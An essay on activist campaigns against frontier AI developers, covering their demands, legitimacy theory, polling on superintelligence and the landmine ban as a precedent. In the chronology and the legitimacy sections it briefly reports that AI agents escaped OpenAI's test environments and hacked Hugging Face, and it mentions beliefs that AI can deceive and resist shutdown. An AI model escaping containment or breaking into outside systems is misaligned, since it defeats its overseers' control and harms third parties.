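# Civil-society campaigns against frontier AI companies

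## The campaigns, their targets and their demands

Since 2023, non-governmental groups in North America and Europe have campaigned against the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Some want the companies to permanently stop building these systems. Others want them to slow down, keep their existing promises, or refuse certain customers and uses. The groups range from a few people willing to sit in a doorway until police remove them to a national coalition whose founders include trade unions. They target a small number of companies, several of which have offices within walking distance of one another in San Francisco.

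### The companies

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those that run the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The defendants in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit that four nonprofits filed in San Francisco, are a reasonable list of the American frontier developers: Anthropic, Google (whose laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI earlier in 2026. Chinese companies also build advanced systems, but Western campaigners have mostly tried to reach them by proposing a treaty.

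Ownership matters to campaigners because outside shareholders can challenge a listed company from within. Google's parent company and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX joined them in June 2026 and Anthropic on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so OpenAI is the only one of the five still in private hands. A listed company must also publish the risks it sees in its own business, which campaigners can quote. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society".

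Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations, companies whose boards must balance shareholders' interests against a stated social mission. OpenAI has a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, alongside the business. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that appoints four of its seven directors. The mission gives campaigners a written promise to hold each company to, though that promise may be weaker than it appears. Anthropic's seven co-founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, can dissolve the trust, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The founders alone hold 50.1% of the votes.

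Anthropic also has more to fear from nervous investors than Google or Meta, because it must keep going back to investors for money while they can pay for AI out of advertising. It was unprofitable when it listed and had taken on $6.2 billion of debt to pay for computing, according to The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026). The listing raised $81.3 billion.

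AI companies sell both to members of the public, who can cancel a chatbot subscription in a minute, and to governments, which buy on a larger scale and for different reasons. When Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) appeared in March 2026, OpenAI had just struck a deal with the Pentagon, while Anthropic was under a government ban.

### Four terms

A campaign is organised, sustained action by non-governmental groups to change what a named target does. Stop the AI Race, a group based in San Francisco, marched on OpenAI and Anthropic in March, July and September 2026. Together these marches count as a campaign, though a one-off protest would not.

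Campaigners may try to influence a company through secondary targets, which are people or organisations it depends on, such as customers, investors, employees, suppliers or regulators. At the September march in San Francisco, protesters urged OpenAI and Anthropic employees to quit and asked the city's mayor to declare a local AI state of emergency (Africanews, *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*, 2026).

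Leverage is the ability to inflict a harm, or withhold a benefit, that the target cares about. Elliot Callender, a 22-year-old who stopped eating outside Anthropic's headquarters in November 2026, was counting on embarrassing the company. Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to fast for forty days or more.

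A concession is a change of conduct or a public commitment that meets a campaign's demand in whole or in part. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reported that Callender listed eight conditions and promised to end his hunger strike if any one of them was met. Anthropic would be making a concession if it put his warning, "AI might kill everyone", on its products, and a partial concession if it used a much milder label.

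### What the groups ask for

Stop AI makes the most far-reaching demand, a permanent, binding international ban on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning systems as capable as people at most cognitive tasks) and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass people. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through an older group, PauseAI, helped start Stop AI in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024. Its members block office entrances and have chained doors shut (Morgan, 2026).

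PauseAI wants governments to stop the training of the most powerful general AI systems at least until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. Its proposal would create an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, allow the training of a general system only where its safety can be guaranteed, and ban the release of models that still have dangerous capabilities. Joep Meindertsma, a software entrepreneur, founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023 after putting his job as a chief executive on hold. By May 2024 it could hold protests in thirteen countries at once. ControlAI, also founded in 2023, seeks binding international limits on superintelligence and works mainly by briefing legislators.

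Stop the AI Race, led by the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi, addresses the companies directly. Its only stated demand, which Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) took from the group's website, is that the head of every major AI lab publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same. The condition is meant to answer the industry's most common excuse for not pausing, that a company which stops alone hands the lead to a less careful rival. Executives who make the commitment give up nothing until their rivals also stop, so those who mean what they say about the danger have little reason to refuse. The weak point is the word "credibly", because training a model requires only a data centre with the right chips, and outsiders cannot easily see whether it is happening.

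The group's demands have been less clear-cut than its slogan. At the July march it also called for an international agreement that would cover China, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*. Under that plan, existing systems would stay in use, training of larger ones would pause, and researchers would move to narrower applications and safety work. Press coverage has added to the confusion. Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* presented the March protest as a call for a complete stop to AI development, which is closer to Stop AI's position than to Trazzi's.

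By late 2026 some protesters had narrowed their demand to one practice, recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is the use of AI systems to develop their successors with little or no human involvement. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed in its November share-offering filing that its technology had passed a threshold calling for precautions against RSI. Callender's first demand was that Anthropic stop RSI. He also wanted the company to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

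Other groups accept that these companies exist and ask them to be honest. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compares what AI companies do with the safety promises they have published. No law requires companies to keep these voluntary promises, so outsiders have to notice when one lapses. Encode, which began in 2020 as a student organisation, backs state and federal AI laws and fought OpenAI's plan to loosen its nonprofit's control over the business.

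QuitGPT, a boycott of ChatGPT that began in early 2026, objects to who benefits from the technology. It first protested against political donations from OpenAI's leadership and, soon afterwards, against the company's work for the Pentagon. PauseAI members had already gathered at OpenAI in February 2024, partly because the company had changed a policy that barred military use.

Irreplaceable, the broadest coalition and the last to form, launched in August 2026 with climate activists, civil-rights leaders and national labour unions among its founders, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026). It wants AI development frozen so that the public and Congress can set rules. The web page for its October walkout, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, lists eighteen partner organisations, including National Nurses United, the Sunrise Movement, the Women's March and Stop the AI Race. Its sister body,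 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, then went to court with Public Citizen (a consumer group), the Heat Initiative (which works on children's online safety) and the Alliance for Secure AI. They asked a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new models.

Common Sense Media is also concerned about children but does not call for a freeze. It has reviewed films and games for parents since 2003 and now campaigns for limits on what chatbots may do with young users.

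### Where they disagree

The campaigns' oldest disagreement is over whether to break the law. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to comply with the law, so Kirchner and Reichstadter, who favoured civil disobedience, needed their own organisation. Both approaches were used outside Anthropic on the day it listed on the stock market. Former Anthropic and OpenAI researchers first called for regulation at a "Stop RSI" rally. Stop AI took over at noon and its members sat down in front of the doors, where police arrested four of them at the building owner's request, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*.

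Groups also argue about how frightening their message should be. Stop AI once marched behind a banner that read "AI Will Kill Us All". Matthew Hall, whom members elected leader in autumn 2025, thought people who get too scared disengage, and he steered the group towards campaigning on surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons as well as extinction. Kirchner resented the change. By Morgan's account, the dispute ended with Hall accusing Kirchner of hitting him and the group expelling Kirchner, and PauseAI quickly said it had no connection with Kirchner.

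A wide coalition includes people with very different fears. Protesters at Irreplaceable's San Francisco rally used placards to complain about the water that data centres use. The climate and community groups that blocked an entrance to Anthropic's Manhattan offices on 9 November were worried that the AI boom could crash the economy, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They can all call for a freeze, but a company could satisfy some of them without slowing any training runs, for example by paying for its water.

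Anyone who asks for a pause rather than a ban accepts that these companies might one day be entitled to carry on, once they have met certain conditions. Stop AI does not accept that under any conditions. If a chief executive signed a conditional pause, Trazzi would count it as a victory, while a supporter of a permanent ban would see it as a very small concession.

Despite this, the activists still protest together. Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025 after internal disputes and went on hunger strike alone. In March 2026 he joined Trazzi's march, as did members of PauseAI and QuitGPT. In November 2026 he was back with Stop AI and was handcuffed.

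### Chronology

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, publishes an open letter asking all AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, which holds its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- November 2023: PauseAI demonstrates outside the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
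- February 2024: PauseAI members protest at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters.
- 13 May 2024: PauseAI supporters protest in thirteen countries ahead of the AI summit in Seoul.
- During 2024: Stop AI forms in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- February 2025: Protests at OpenAI's headquarters lead to criminal charges against Reichstadter and another Stop AI member.
- September 2025: Reichstadter begins a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, and Trazzi starts his own outside Google DeepMind in London.
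- November 2025: An investigator serves a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on stage, for the trial of Stop AI members. Stop AI expels Kirchner the same month.
- February 2026: Pull the Plug, a new British group, calls a march at OpenAI's London offices.
- 21 March 2026: Nearly 200 people march with Stop the AI Race from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI.
- 11 July 2026: Stop the AI Race marches again in San Francisco. Financial Express puts the crowd at about 400, Hindustan Times at over 200.
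- July 2026: AI agents escape from OpenAI's test environments and hack Hugging Face, an AI platform. Campaigners cite the incident from then on.
- August 2026: Irreplaceable launches.
- 17 September 2026: Dozens march from OpenAI to Anthropic and on to San Francisco's City Hall.
- 20 October 2026: Irreplaceable holds walkouts across 50 US cities and college campuses. About two dozen people turn up at OpenAI.
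- 9 November 2026: Police arrest five people at Anthropic's Manhattan offices.
- 12 November 2026: Four nonprofits sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq. More than 100 people demonstrate at its headquarters, by the count of Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*.
- 23 November 2026: Callender begins his hunger strike outside Anthropic.
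- 2 December 2026: Callender reaches his tenth day without food, as Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports.

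## What it means to challenge a company's legitimacy

Sociologists call a company legitimate when people generally believe that its conduct is proper and that it is entitled to act as it does. That belief is worth money because most people will deal only with organisations they consider legitimate, as *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016) concluded from a review of about 1,300 publications and conference papers. For example, many gamblers who buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. Legitimate organisations can also choose their own products and methods without explaining themselves. Delegitimising a company means weakening this belief so that others withdraw their support or permission.

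### Three kinds of legitimacy

*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when people accept it because it is useful to them, and moral legitimacy when they think it does what is right. It has cognitive legitimacy when people understand what it is and take it for granted, and it may not occur to them that the world could do without it.

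Campaigners who attack an AI developer's pragmatic legitimacy tell people they are getting a bad deal. The unions in Irreplaceable can tell their members that employers are buying chatbots to replace them. Some businesspeople make a similar attack for their own reasons. *Big Tech’s top executives warn enterprises are giving away too much* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned corporate customers that they are paying for AI twice, and that other executives and investors share his worry about how much businesses give away to the labs. Campaigners have a harder time making this case because many people find the products useful. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) found that 46% of American adults used AI tools at least once a week.

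Most campaign messages attack moral legitimacy. PauseAI objected to OpenAI working with the military, Common Sense Media objects to how chatbots interact with children, and Callender wanted Anthropic to print a warning of human extinction on its products. These attacks can persuade even people who like the product, although people often keep using products they disapprove of.

The companies' cognitive legitimacy is probably the hardest to shake. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) sums up the labs' message to the public as "Get on the AI train or get left behind", and much of the public seems to believe it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67% expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, yet 64% thought it should never be developed, or only once it was known to be safe. Many Americans therefore expect something they do not want, and campaigners need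 to convince them that the technology is optional more than that it is dangerous. Trazzi's conditional pause suits this purpose, because a chief executive who agreed to it would be admitting that the labs could all stop if they chose to.

People seldom reconsider an organisation they take for granted until something shocks them into it, according to research that Deephouse and colleagues describe. Campaigners could point to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 as such a shock.

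### Legal permission and social licence

A company can obey every law and still lack legitimacy. Deephouse and colleagues treat legal rules as one of four standards that people apply, alongside usefulness, morality and cultural familiarity. They mention companies that left the arms industry because of the stigma attached to it, although the law had not required them to leave. People can also see an illegal act as legitimate. Stop AI's members break the law when they sit down in front of Anthropic's doors, and they hope onlookers will think they are right to do it.

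Mining companies learned early that they needed public approval as well as government permits, and they called that approval a "social licence to operate". *The Social Licence to Operate* traces the modern use of the phrase to James Cooney, who spoke at a World Bank conference in March 1997. He had noticed that local communities, sometimes with the help of international campaign groups, could impose serious costs on a mine that already had its permits. *Questioning the origin of the expression 'social licence to operate'* (2026) defines the term as the extent to which communities and other stakeholders approve of a project, company or organisation. Losing that approval can endanger a company's legal licence. Bruce Harvey, an Australian mining veteran quoted in IHRB's *Government Approval Not Enough, Businesses Need Social License*, warned companies that without broad local support "you won't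 get your legal license". Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton's *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* likewise lists stricter enforcement and tighter permits among the effects of social pressure on businesses.

The idea of a social licence fits AI developers less well than mining companies. A mine has neighbours, who can block the road to it, but if advanced AI endangers everyone, no particular community can grant or refuse the licence. Data centres are an exception, since they need land, water and power from a particular place. There is also no agreed way to tell when a company has lost its social licence, so campaigners can easily claim that it has while the company claims that it hasn't.

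Some executives have nevertheless adopted the vocabulary. Nadella said that the AI industry must now do "the hard work in earning the social permission", according to Fox Business' *Microsoft CEO has a warning about the AI race*. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports that he also said people should not feel that a few firms get to decide their future. Microsoft sells cheaper alternatives to the frontier models, so Nadella had a commercial reason to criticise the companies that make them, but he still conceded that the industry does not yet have the permission it needs.

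### Why reform can help the target

Telling a company that it does its job badly is different from telling it that the job should not exist. Hirsch and Andrews, earlier sociologists whose work Deephouse and colleagues draw on, called the first a performance challenge and the second a value challenge. The Midas Project makes a performance challenge when it catches a developer breaking a safety promise. This implies that a developer that kept its promises would not deserve criticism on that point. Stop AI makes a value challenge, because it would object to a company building superintelligence even if the company worked carefully and kept every promise.

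A successful performance challenge can leave the target stronger. Deephouse and colleagues describe four conditions an organisation can be in: accepted (nobody thinks to question it), proper (someone has examined it and it passed), debated, or illegitimate (society thinks it should reform radically or cease to exist). Frontier developers are now debated. An inspection regime would give them a way to become proper, and people who have no time to investigate a company often accept it because a state agency has done so.

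If Congress required AI companies to test their models as drug companies test medicines, a model that passed would carry federal approval, which could reassure hospitals and schools that had doubts about buying it. About three-quarters of Americans would like such a requirement, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Anyone who trusts the tests should be pleased, but a supporter of a permanent ban who backed the requirement would have helped give the industry official approval it had never had.

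The effect of a safety requirement depends on how demanding its test is. If no company can pass, the requirement amounts to a ban until one can. Reforms also give campaigners a standard to hold companies to, and the Midas Project's work depends on such standards. But a group that wants to end an industry should be wary of asking for a test that the industry can pass.

### The argument from consent

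The main argument that frontier developers have no right to do what they do runs as follows:

1. The companies are imposing a grave risk on everyone.
2. Their own leaders say so.
3. The people exposed to the risk have not consented to it.
4. No elected body has authorised it.
5. Therefore the companies are not entitled to proceed.

The conclusion also requires the premise that nobody may impose a grave risk on others without their consent or the approval of a body that can decide on their behalf. Most people accept something like this for nuclear reactors and new medicines but not for every new product, so the argument depends heavily on how grave the risk is.

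Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues for the first premise in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extraordinarily unlikely and went ahead. Nobody has done an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and leading researchers say they see no way to control it. Others think the danger is imaginary or remote. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has dismissed the existential risk of AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

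A developer could also accept everything Browne says and reply that it has not built superintelligence, so it is not yet imposing the risk he describes. This reply holds only if the company can tell when it is getting close to superintelligence and would stop in time. Anthropic has found it harder to make this reply since its disclosure about recursive self-improvement.

The second premise is evidence for the first, because companies do not usually say that their product might be catastrophic, and people tend to believe them when they do. But these admissions are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic put its warning of catastrophe in a prospectus, where companies list every danger they can think of because investors may sue over one they left out. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused an Anthropic executive of "fear-mongering" in October 2025. An executive may also sincerely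 believe both that the technology is dangerous and that the world is safer with his company leading its development.

The companies' defenders point to the benefits. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 83% of respondents thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI as capable as human experts. If consent were strictly required, these benefits would be irrelevant, just as a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation would help. But societies do not require strict consent. Governments build roads without asking every pedestrian, knowing that people will die on them. The third premise is therefore not enough by itself, and the argument depends on whether someone with the authority to weigh the risks and benefits for everyone has done so. Delay would also harm people without their consent if advanced AI would have cured them.

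Companies answer the fourth premise by saying that a lawful business does not need a mandate. No parliament voted to authorise the smartphone, they can argue, and a country in which inventors needed permission for everything would have very few inventions. Campaigners reply that advanced AI belongs with reactors and medicines, which do need permission in advance. If the first premise is true, the campaigners are right, and the companies are relying on lawmakers not having caught up with them. The absence of a law is little evidence of what the public has agreed to.

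A stronger version of the companies' answer is that elected governments have now heard the warnings and decided not to act on them. Sacks and Kratsios worked for an elected president, and voters who dislike his AI policy can choose someone else. This argument is awkward for campaigners in the United States, but it does not give the companies legitimacy in the rest of the world. Kenyans and Brazilians would also die in the scenario that Browne fears, and they cannot vote in American elections.

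Developers also argue that if they stopped, a rival would carry on. This may well be true, and it matters a great deal to whether stopping would do any good. But it does not show that they are entitled to continue, just as a burglar has no right to rob a house because another burglar would. The argument better supports all the companies stopping together, as a conditional pause proposes.

Finally, companies can say that governments should set the limits, and most campaigners agree. Browne wants Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it worldwide. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million to a political action committee that pushes for AI regulation. He can therefore make this argument with some consistency, but a company that lobbies against limits cannot, because it helps create the gap in the law that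 it relies on.

The argument from consent is therefore strongest against a company that accepts the danger is real but fights regulation. Further argument about consent will not persuade someone who thinks the danger is negligible, because they have no reason to accept the conclusion.

### The superintelligence statement

Campaigners made the claim about consent most clearly on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The short statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in". A company that had solved every technical problem would therefore still have to wait for the public to agree.

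The signatories were unusually varied and included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders, a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The total later reached 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through the petition group Ekō. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) points out that Silicon Valley had ignored the institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause.

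In the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, makes the accusation directly: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The release also includes supporters' replies to the argument that superintelligence would bring benefits. The actor Stephen Fry says people do not need superintelligence to get the most out of AI, and other signatories say specialised tools could cure diseases without it. They may be right, but nobody knows how much narrow tools can achieve, and the companies are betting that general systems will achieve more.

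Stuart Russell, another AI researcher who signed, said the proposal was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description covers the first condition but omits the second. The statement also does not define buy-in, which could mean a referendum, an act of Congress or a series of favorable polls, and could be required of Americans alone or of everyone. Browne, who also signed, interprets buy-in as "widespread public consent", which is no easier to measure.

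The vague wording helped people who agree on little else sign the same document. It also commits them to accepting that the public might one day approve.

### What the polls show

The institute released its poll alongside the statement. Bryson Gillette Insights interviewed 2,000 American adults by text message and online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. The pollsters first gave respondents a description of superhuman AI as a system that far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. They then asked how it should be developed:

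| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Nobody should ever develop it | 30% |
| Develop it only after confirming that people can control it and make it safe | 34% |
| Ambiguous | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 16% |

The first two rows make up the 64% that campaigners quote. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* described this as 64% agreement with the statement. Almost half of those people wanted something stricter than the statement, which allows the prohibition to end. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further, saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone as agreeing with him except the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible. His 95% includes people who had no clear view and roughly a tenth of adults who were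 content with normal business.

Respondents read a description of the debate in which proponents expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks, which is fair. They also read that many researchers believe AI could go from expert-level to superhuman within months or even weeks. Most people had probably not considered that before, and it may have made them more cautious.

The institute emphasises that people who know more about AI worry more. Among those who did best on the pollsters' quiz, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who did worst. However, the quiz gave marks for believing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. Worried respondents were more likely to get those questions right, so the quiz's design may explain part of the gap.

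Some answers were also inconsistent. More than half of the respondents who worked in AI supported unrestricted development, and even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. The group was small, but the result is a reminder that people often readily agree with the statements they are given in a poll.

Other polls asked about AI in general and found a public that is uneasy rather than hostile:

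- YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,122 adult citizens between 8 and 11 August 2025 whether AI's effects on society would be positive or negative. Only 32% expected them to be very or somewhat positive.
- The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults between 7 and 16 October 2025 and found mixed views, with respondents seeing both risks and benefits.
- Quinnipiac University (2026), in a national poll of adults published on 30 March, found low trust in AI and more concern than excitement. Even so, 51% had used AI tools to research topics they were curious about.
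- A Pew study of April 2025, which the Future of Life Institute cites, found that 59% of adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

Of these polls, Pew's comes closest to measuring the companies' legitimacy, and its result is bad for them. None of the polls measures consent, which requires people to understand a specific proposal and be able to refuse it. Poll respondents give an opinion in a few seconds, and nothing happens as a result. The polls do make it hard for a company to claim that it has Americans' approval. But they don't show what people would choose if stopping meant waiting longer for a cancer drug, and they don't cover the other 95% or so of the world's population.

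Polls also show that the public does not particularly want to decide for itself whether and how to develop advanced AI. When the Future of Life Institute's pollsters asked who should decide, respondents favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators, with technology companies in fourth place.

### Who authorised the campaigners?

If companies need public authority to build AI, it seems fair to ask what authority activists have to try to stop them. The public did not elect the campaigners either. Stop AI's members chose their own leader, but the Future of Life Institute has staff and donors rather than voters, and Callender speaks for himself.

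Campaigners usually don't need the public's consent. A campaigner who asks a company to stop is exercising free speech, and the company can ignore the request. The argument from consent applies to people who impose grave risks on others, which peaceful protesters don't do. The question becomes more serious when campaigners block an office or claim to speak for everybody. Aguirre, for example, complained that nobody had asked humanity, then said that his institute had done so, when it had asked 2,000 Americans.

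Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) are not elected, so scholars of business ethics have looked for other grounds for their legitimacy. *The Moral Legitimacy of NGOs as Partners of Corporations* (Baur and Palazzo, 2011) judges an NGO's claim to act for the common good by procedural standards drawn from the theory of deliberative democracy. On this view, how a group argues and behaves matters more than how many people it represents. This is a reasonable standard for AI campaigners, and Tegmark's 95% figure does not meet it.

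Closeness to companies is also a risk. Baur's *Actual and normative terms of the interaction between NGOs and corporations* describes how NGOs that work with corporations take on more business-like roles until the two are hard to tell apart, which she calls co-optation. Groups that want reform are more exposed to this than groups that want a ban, because they need something from the companies. For example, the Future of Life Institute grades developers on safety partly through a survey, which five leading companies answered for the first time in 2025. The institute would lose that information if the companies stopped replying.

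Critics also ask who funds the campaigns. The institute organised the superintelligence statement, released the poll that supported it and gives money to the publisher of Transformer, one of the outlets that covered both. Transformer disclosed the donation in its article, but readers who came across the statement, poll and article separately might still have mistaken one organisation's work for three independent signs of public alarm. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar national campaign for AI regulation. Industry money also supports regulation, including the $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, which makes it easier for opponents to dismiss safety campaigns as a front for a company that wants rules to burden its rivals. Donors' motives don't affect whether a risk is real, but they are a good reason for campaign groups to publish their accounts.

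Some critics on the left think that warnings of extinction help to advertise the companies' products, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, called the industry's measures of progress towards AGI "narrow, vague, and self-serving" and complained about tests with grandiose names such as Humanity's Last Exam. In Suchman's terms, their argument is that campaigners who warn about superintelligence attack the companies' moral legitimacy but boost their pragmatic legitimacy. The argument has some merit, especially when the warning comes from a company raising money. It was more persuasive in June 2025, when AI Now published its report, than after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was bad publicity, because OpenAI's customers could reasonably conclude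 that the product itself was dangerous.

A related complaint is that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing. This could be true, since legislators and journalists have limited time. But many of the groups that warn about extinction also work on present harms. The superintelligence statement mentions lost jobs and civil liberties as well as extinction, and in March 2026 the Future of Life Institute agreed to help Florida train crisis counsellors to handle harm from AI companion apps.

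## How weapons campaigns changed what states accept

Antipersonnel landmines, which explode when someone steps on them, were standard equipment in most armies in the early 1990s. In December 1997 more than 120 states signed a treaty in Ottawa promising never to use, make or trade them again. Non-governmental groups had begun campaigning for a ban only five years earlier. Campaigners have since tried similar methods on cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which powerful states were less willing to give up. In each case they tried to attach a stigma to the weapon, a mark of disgrace that harms anyone associated with it.

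### The landmine campaign

Six organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) chose the campaign as a hard test of activists' influence, because governments rarely let outsiders tell them what their armies need. He argued that the campaigners had taught states a new view of their own interests.

Campaigners against landmines began with the victims. In 1991 two human rights groups had reported that about one in every 236 Cambodians had lost a limb to a mine. Campaigners gathered similar figures elsewhere, along with photographs of amputees, many of them farmers and children hurt long after the fighting had stopped. The photographs were harder to dispute than some of the numbers. The claim that 100 million mines lay in the ground was little better than a guess, and the US State Department later put the figure at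 60 to 70 million.

Until then, governments had mostly let their armies decide how to use mines. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, required armies to record their minefields but let them keep laying mines. Campaigners argued that no army could use mines responsibly, because either a soldier or a child can set one off and it stays armed after the war. The laws of war already forbade indiscriminate attacks, so governments only had to apply a principle they had long accepted.

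As a result, governments had to explain in public why they needed mines, and campaigners no longer had to show that armies could manage without them. In 1996 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of 26 conflicts which found that mines had not played a major part in deciding any of them. Dozens of serving and retired officers, including generals, endorsed the study, contradicting defence ministers who called mines essential.

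The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons reviewed its rules on mines in 1995 and 1996. They decide by consensus, so any one of them could block a ban, and they agreed only on tighter restrictions. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited sympathetic governments to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996, where he surprised them with a challenge to return and sign a ban by the end of 1997. Norway, Austria and South Africa, which had diplomatic influence and no great need for mines, helped to lead the talks that followed.

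The final negotiations took place in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that let a two-thirds majority settle disagreements. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, among other changes. The other countries refused, and it did not sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out, so the treaty did not bind the countries with the largest mine stockpiles. In *Jody Williams Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, Williams, who coordinated the campaign, takes the treaty as proof that small and middle powers can work with civil society to solve humanitarian problems.

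### How a norm spreads

A norm is a shared standard of proper behaviour. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a norm spreads between states in three stages. First, people they call norm entrepreneurs persuade a few governments to adopt it. Once enough states adopt it, the norm reaches a tipping point and cascades, as governments copy one another even without pressure at home. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it, as most have with the norm against slavery.

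Their best numbers come from votes for women. Campaigners needed more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, to win the vote in twenty states. About forty-eight more countries followed in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point at roughly a third of all states, and the landmine ban had the support of 60 governments, about that share, by May 1997. (They write that 124 states ratified the treaty that December, but they mean signed. Williams counted 121 signatures and three ratifications.)

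It also matters which states sign up, because some are critical, either because a ban can't achieve its purpose without them or because other states look up to them. Britain and France, which both made landmines, came to support the landmine ban in mid-1997. South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela was influential throughout Africa.

Finnemore and Sikkink argue that governments join a cascade for their reputation. They want other states to accept them as respectable members of a group, and their leaders want to think well of themselves. Approval abroad also helps a government at home, because citizens judge it partly by what foreigners say about it.

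Drawing on work by Keck and Sikkink, the article suggests that norms against bodily harm to innocent people spread especially well when there is a short causal chain between the act and the injury. With landmines, that chain is about as short as it can be. The temperance movement, by contrast, never reached a tipping point, although many of its organisers also campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage.

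The theory explains successes better than it predicts them. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do, and the one-third figure describes past cases that did tip.

### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters smaller bomblets over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines, so campaigners could reuse the landmine argument. The United Nations estimated that Israel fired up to four million bomblets into southern Lebanon in 2006, most in the last three days of the war. When CCW members failed that November to agree on negotiating a ban, Norway invited willing states to negotiate one outside the CCW. They finished the text in May 2008, and 94 states signed it in December.

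Armies valued cluster munitions more than landmines, so the campaigners had to concede more. The treaty banning them exempts some weapons with fewer than ten bomblets, if each bomblet can pick out a single target and destroy itself if it misses. It also lets members join military operations with allies who use cluster munitions, which mattered to European governments that expected to fight alongside the Americans.

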